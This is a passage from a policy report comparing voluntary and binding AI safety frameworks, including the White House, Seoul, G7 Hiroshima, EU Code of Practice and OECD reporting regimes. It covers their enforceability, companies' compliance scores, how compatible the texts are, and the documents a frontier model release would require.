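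The voluntary texts contain no penalties of their own, but the lawyers Schildkraut and Millar argue that the White House commitments could have some legal force in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, which may include a company that publicly promises to test its models and then does not. The FTC has punished companies for breaking privacy policies they had adopted voluntarily, a situation Schildkraut and Millar call "somewhat analogous".

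They write only that the commitments "potentially" became enforceable, and they cite no case about AI safety promises. Vague wording would be an obstacle, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A breach would be easier to prove under a Seoul safety framework with published thresholds. The Hiroshima Code would be harder to enforce because it has no signatories, so the FTC would first need a public statement from a company claiming to follow it.

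### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Wang and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, and scored all sixteen companies on each. A company received a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

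The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had joined only in July 2024, about five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, averaging 17% across three indicators. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it.

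These figures measure what companies disclosed, not the share of promises they kept. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well but keep its methods quiet to avoid helping thieves, or it may have given a government information that it is not free to reveal. The researchers may also have missed some documents, and some signatories largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The low score on security is therefore good evidence that the public cannot tell whether companies kept this promise, though it only weakly suggests that their security is poor.

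A high score is also not proof that the commitments changed a company's behaviour. The company may have been red-teaming its models before July 2023 and would have continued without them. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each promise.

Companies can also change their promises. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that Anthropic decided in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. That decision is relevant to the Seoul promise to hold back models that are too risky. The Seoul companies write their own frameworks and can revise them without approval from any authority.

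Anthropic has also signed the EU Code, which requires more steps to change a framework. A signatory must record how and why it changed the framework, keep it at least state of the art, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of approving it. The Code's rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks applies whatever the company's framework contains. A company could withdraw from the EU Code as well, but it would still have to satisfy the AI Office that it was assessing and reducing systemic risks under Article 55.

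## Does following one help a company comply with another?

A company gets no formal credit under any of these texts for following another. In March 2024 the think tank CSIS proposed that the G7 make the Hiroshima Code detailed enough for the EU to grant developers who followed it a presumption of conformity. The same practices would then count under both the Code and EU rules.

### The presumption-of-conformity proposal

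Article 56(1) of the AI Act (CSIS used its draft number, 52) requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account, and the proposal relied on that duty. Members of the European Parliament told CSIS that the Hiroshima Code was the best available starting point, but CSIS thought the Code's eleven actions were too vague for developers to implement as written. It recommended that the G7 take about eleven months, until February 2025, to improve them and that the OECD monitor how companies applied them.

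That duty is a weak basis for concluding so much, because an office can take a document into account without using it. The decision also belonged to the EU's executive, whereas CSIS had consulted parliamentarians. The paper's Japanese funding is another reason for caution.

Caroli describes a more basic obstacle in a later CSIS paper, *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Under EU law, only harmonised standards can confer a presumption of conformity. European standards bodies write these on a specific mandate from the Commission, which then assesses the result. Even the EU's own Code of Practice does not qualify, though Caroli expected formal Commission approval to give it similar effects. The Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which G7 governments negotiated, is even further from qualifying.

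In the end the EU wrote its own code. About 1,000 people attended the first plenary meeting in September 2024, and the AI Office invited the OECD only as an observer. On 1 August 2025, three weeks after publishing the final text, the Commission issued an opinion that the code was an "adequate tool" for showing compliance, according to the law firm Metaverse Law.

The G7 took CSIS's advice on monitoring but not on the Code itself, whose eleven actions it left unchanged. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains that the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Code. By July 2025, the hope was instead that EU rules would influence international ones. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wrote, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*,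 that the chapter could be "a starting point for global standards".

### How compatible are the texts?

Habuka and Socol de la Osa are optimistic. They compared the Code's eleven actions with laws and guidance in Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, and found "a high degree of interoperability". They published the analysis in CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2024) and updated it in a journal article, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025).

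The Hiroshima Code might make compliance easier even if no government changes its laws. For example, companies can refer to it in contracts, and courts may consider it when deciding whether a developer is liable for harm. Governments could also build it into national rules by citing it, using the same content or formally incorporating it.

Their comparison mainly shows that governments address the same subjects, which is a weak form of agreement. For example, a law might require companies to report incidents within two days, while a voluntary text sets no deadline. Both cover incidents, but a company that follows the voluntary text may well break the law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa acknowledge that the Code's lack of specificity limits its practical use, and they propose shared definitions, standard templates for transparency reports and clear formats for sharing information about incidents.

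Most of the routes into national law that the article identified have not worked out. One was for Canada to use the Code in its AI bill, but the bill died in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued. Another was President Biden's executive order, which ended the same month. Both routes had closed before the article appeared on 14 February. The article also suggested that the EU's code of practice could cite or absorb the Hiroshima Code, but the EU produced a far more detailed text of its own. Japan is the exception, since it put the Hiroshima principles directly into its AI Guidelines for Business, but those are voluntary too.

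Schildkraut and Millar, the Arnold & Porter lawyers who see no consensus beneath the Code's general principles, apply a stricter test: they consider rules interoperable only when complying with one amounts to complying with all. They did not expect this to happen soon. They compared AI with privacy law, where inconsistent rules lead some companies to pay for separate procedures and others to stay out of certain markets. They predicted that AI companies would have to meet the most prescriptive law or block their products where they could not comply. They were more hopeful about technical standards, which might eventually produce the agreement that governments had not reached.

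Howell and Ifayemi mention a weaker test, whether complying with one framework makes it easier to comply with another. They expected inconsistencies to arise as governments added detail. To prevent this, they urged the G7 to develop the Hiroshima Code during Canada's 2025 presidency, in step with the EU's drafting.

The final EU Code of Practice supports Schildkraut and Millar on the strict test. A developer can follow every action in the Hiroshima Code without setting a measurable risk tier, justifying a release to the AI Office or meeting a deadline for reporting an incident. On the weaker test, following one text does help with the other, but mostly when a company starts with the EU Code. It will then have done much of what the G7 recommends, apart from things like research on societal risks and work on global problems.

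Howell and Ifayemi's warning has only partly come true. The EU's added detail widened the gap between the texts, but a company can still do everything the EU requires on training data, incidents and dangerous capabilities without going against the G7's advice. One reason is that the G7 never added detail of its own, so the Hiroshima Code is too general to contradict much. Two detailed codes drafted separately could easily have set different deadlines or thresholds.

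### The OECD reporting framework

The OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025. The first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, covering topics from risk identification to work on global problems. Most of the questions are open-ended, such as how an organisation protects intellectual property. The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily the organisation can gather the information.

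OECD staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, according to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for acting contrary to what it reported. This is the closest thing to a penalty in the Hiroshima process, but the organisation would lose only its listing on a web page.

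The most thorough outside study is by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, which the Brookings Institution published with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society group. They read all 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports turned out to be very uneven:

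- **Length:** they ran from 9 to 60 pages. Microsoft's had 60, OpenAI's 30 and Anthropic's 10.
- **Scope:** thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models.
- **Comparability:** eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. A third relied heavily on links to outside pages, which their owners can change or delete.
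- **Verification:** most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. They described red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well it worked.

Three companies that filed reports (Google, Microsoft and Amazon) donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. These ties are little reason to distrust the findings about the reports, since those findings are mostly critical and anyone can check them. The survey is weaker evidence, because the researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail, and the proportion across the industry is probably lower.

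For a regulator, the reports have a more basic limitation. The AI Office needs evidence about a particular model, and most organisations described themselves.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) described it as simpler for small companies and better aligned with other approaches to risk management. The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions, many with checkboxes, and marks which ones suit model developers, application developers and deployers. Bogen and colleagues had recommended both changes. They had also wanted organisations to disclose whether anyone had independently audited their answers, but the form has no question about that.

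The form refers to the EU Code of Practice twice. Organisations can name it as a framework they use to define risks, and can tick it in a list of standards and codes they use or help to develop. A note to the question on risk thresholds cites the Seoul commitments. The form does not mention the White House commitments.

The EU's influence is clearest in the question on copyright, though the OECD does not cite the EU Code there. Companies can tick boxes for having a copyright policy, avoiding pirate sites, not circumventing technical protections, respecting machine-readable opt-outs, limiting outputs that infringe copyright and giving rights holders a point of contact. All of these are also in the EU Code's copyright chapter. But the same question has boxes for "transformative" data preparation and "non-consumptive" use, terms American companies use to argue that they can lawfully train on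 copyrighted work without permission. A company can tick either set or both. This supports Schildkraut and Millar's argument, since the governments involved share a form but still have no common rule on training data.

A company cannot submit its EU documents in place of answers on the form, but it can link to those it has published, and most sections have an optional space for supporting material. A report also does not count towards compliance elsewhere. The OECD warns participants that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". By 19 November 2026, the OECD's website listed 35 reports from that year. More than 50 organisations had pledged to file one, including Mistral AI, which was not yet on the list.

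### What one model release requires

OpenAI has signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, and it filed reports with the OECD in April 2025 and October 2026. Suppose it now releases a new flagship model in Europe and the United States, and the model poses systemic risk under the AI Act. The table lists the main documents it would need.

| Document | Where the duty or promise comes from | What OpenAI can reuse |
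|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Seoul commitments; EU Code | Its existing framework, with any additions the EU Code requires |
| Public report on capabilities, limits and tests | White House commitments; Hiroshima Code; Seoul commitments | One report can serve all three |
| Model report for the AI Office | EU Code | Test results from the public report; much of the reasoning is new |
| Technical documentation for the AI Office and for firms that build on the model | Article 53; EU Code | Some facts from the public report; the rest is new |
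| Public summary of training content | Article 53 | Little, unless the training data is largely the same as before |
| Copyright policy | Article 53; EU Code | The existing policy, if it is up to date |
| OECD report | Reporting framework | The October 2026 report, until the next annual update |

A company that follows one of the three voluntary texts needs to do little extra work to follow the others. OpenAI, for example, already publishes a "system card" with each major model, which describes the model's abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. A single card, if thorough enough, can meet the promises on public reporting made in Washington and Seoul and the corresponding action in the Hiroshima Code.

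OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows this kind of reuse. The company explained how it classifies risks by summarising its safety framework, under which a model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release and one rated "Critical" needs them before further development. For red-teaming, it drew on the system card for GPT-4o, a model that more than 100 outside testers had examined. Its answer on copyright described how it filters out pirate sites and respects opt-outs, information it could also use in an EU copyright policy.

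EU rules create most of the new work. In the model report, OpenAI has to justify this particular release. The technical documentation includes details that leading developers often keep secret, such as the model's size, the computation used in training and the energy consumed. OpenAI could not paste these documents unedited into its next OECD report, because the OECD publishes every answer in full and bars confidential information. It could safely copy its OECD answers into the EU documents, but this would not help much, because those answers describe company-wide practice and contain little about how the new model performed.

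The safety framework is the document companies can best reuse from one set of rules to another. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared companies' existing practices with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which contained sixteen commitments on systemic risk. For each measure under those commitments, they searched the safety frameworks, model reports and other public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, for relevant passages. They found passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

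That is good evidence that the drafters built largely on what some leading companies already said they did, but weaker evidence that those companies would comply. A passage can be relevant to a measure and still promise less than the measure requires, and the researchers state that their mapping does not indicate legal compliance. Five companies may also be fewer than half of those they studied. The final safety chapter has ten commitments rather than the draft's sixteen, so OpenAI would have to check its framework against the final wording before relying on any match with the draft.
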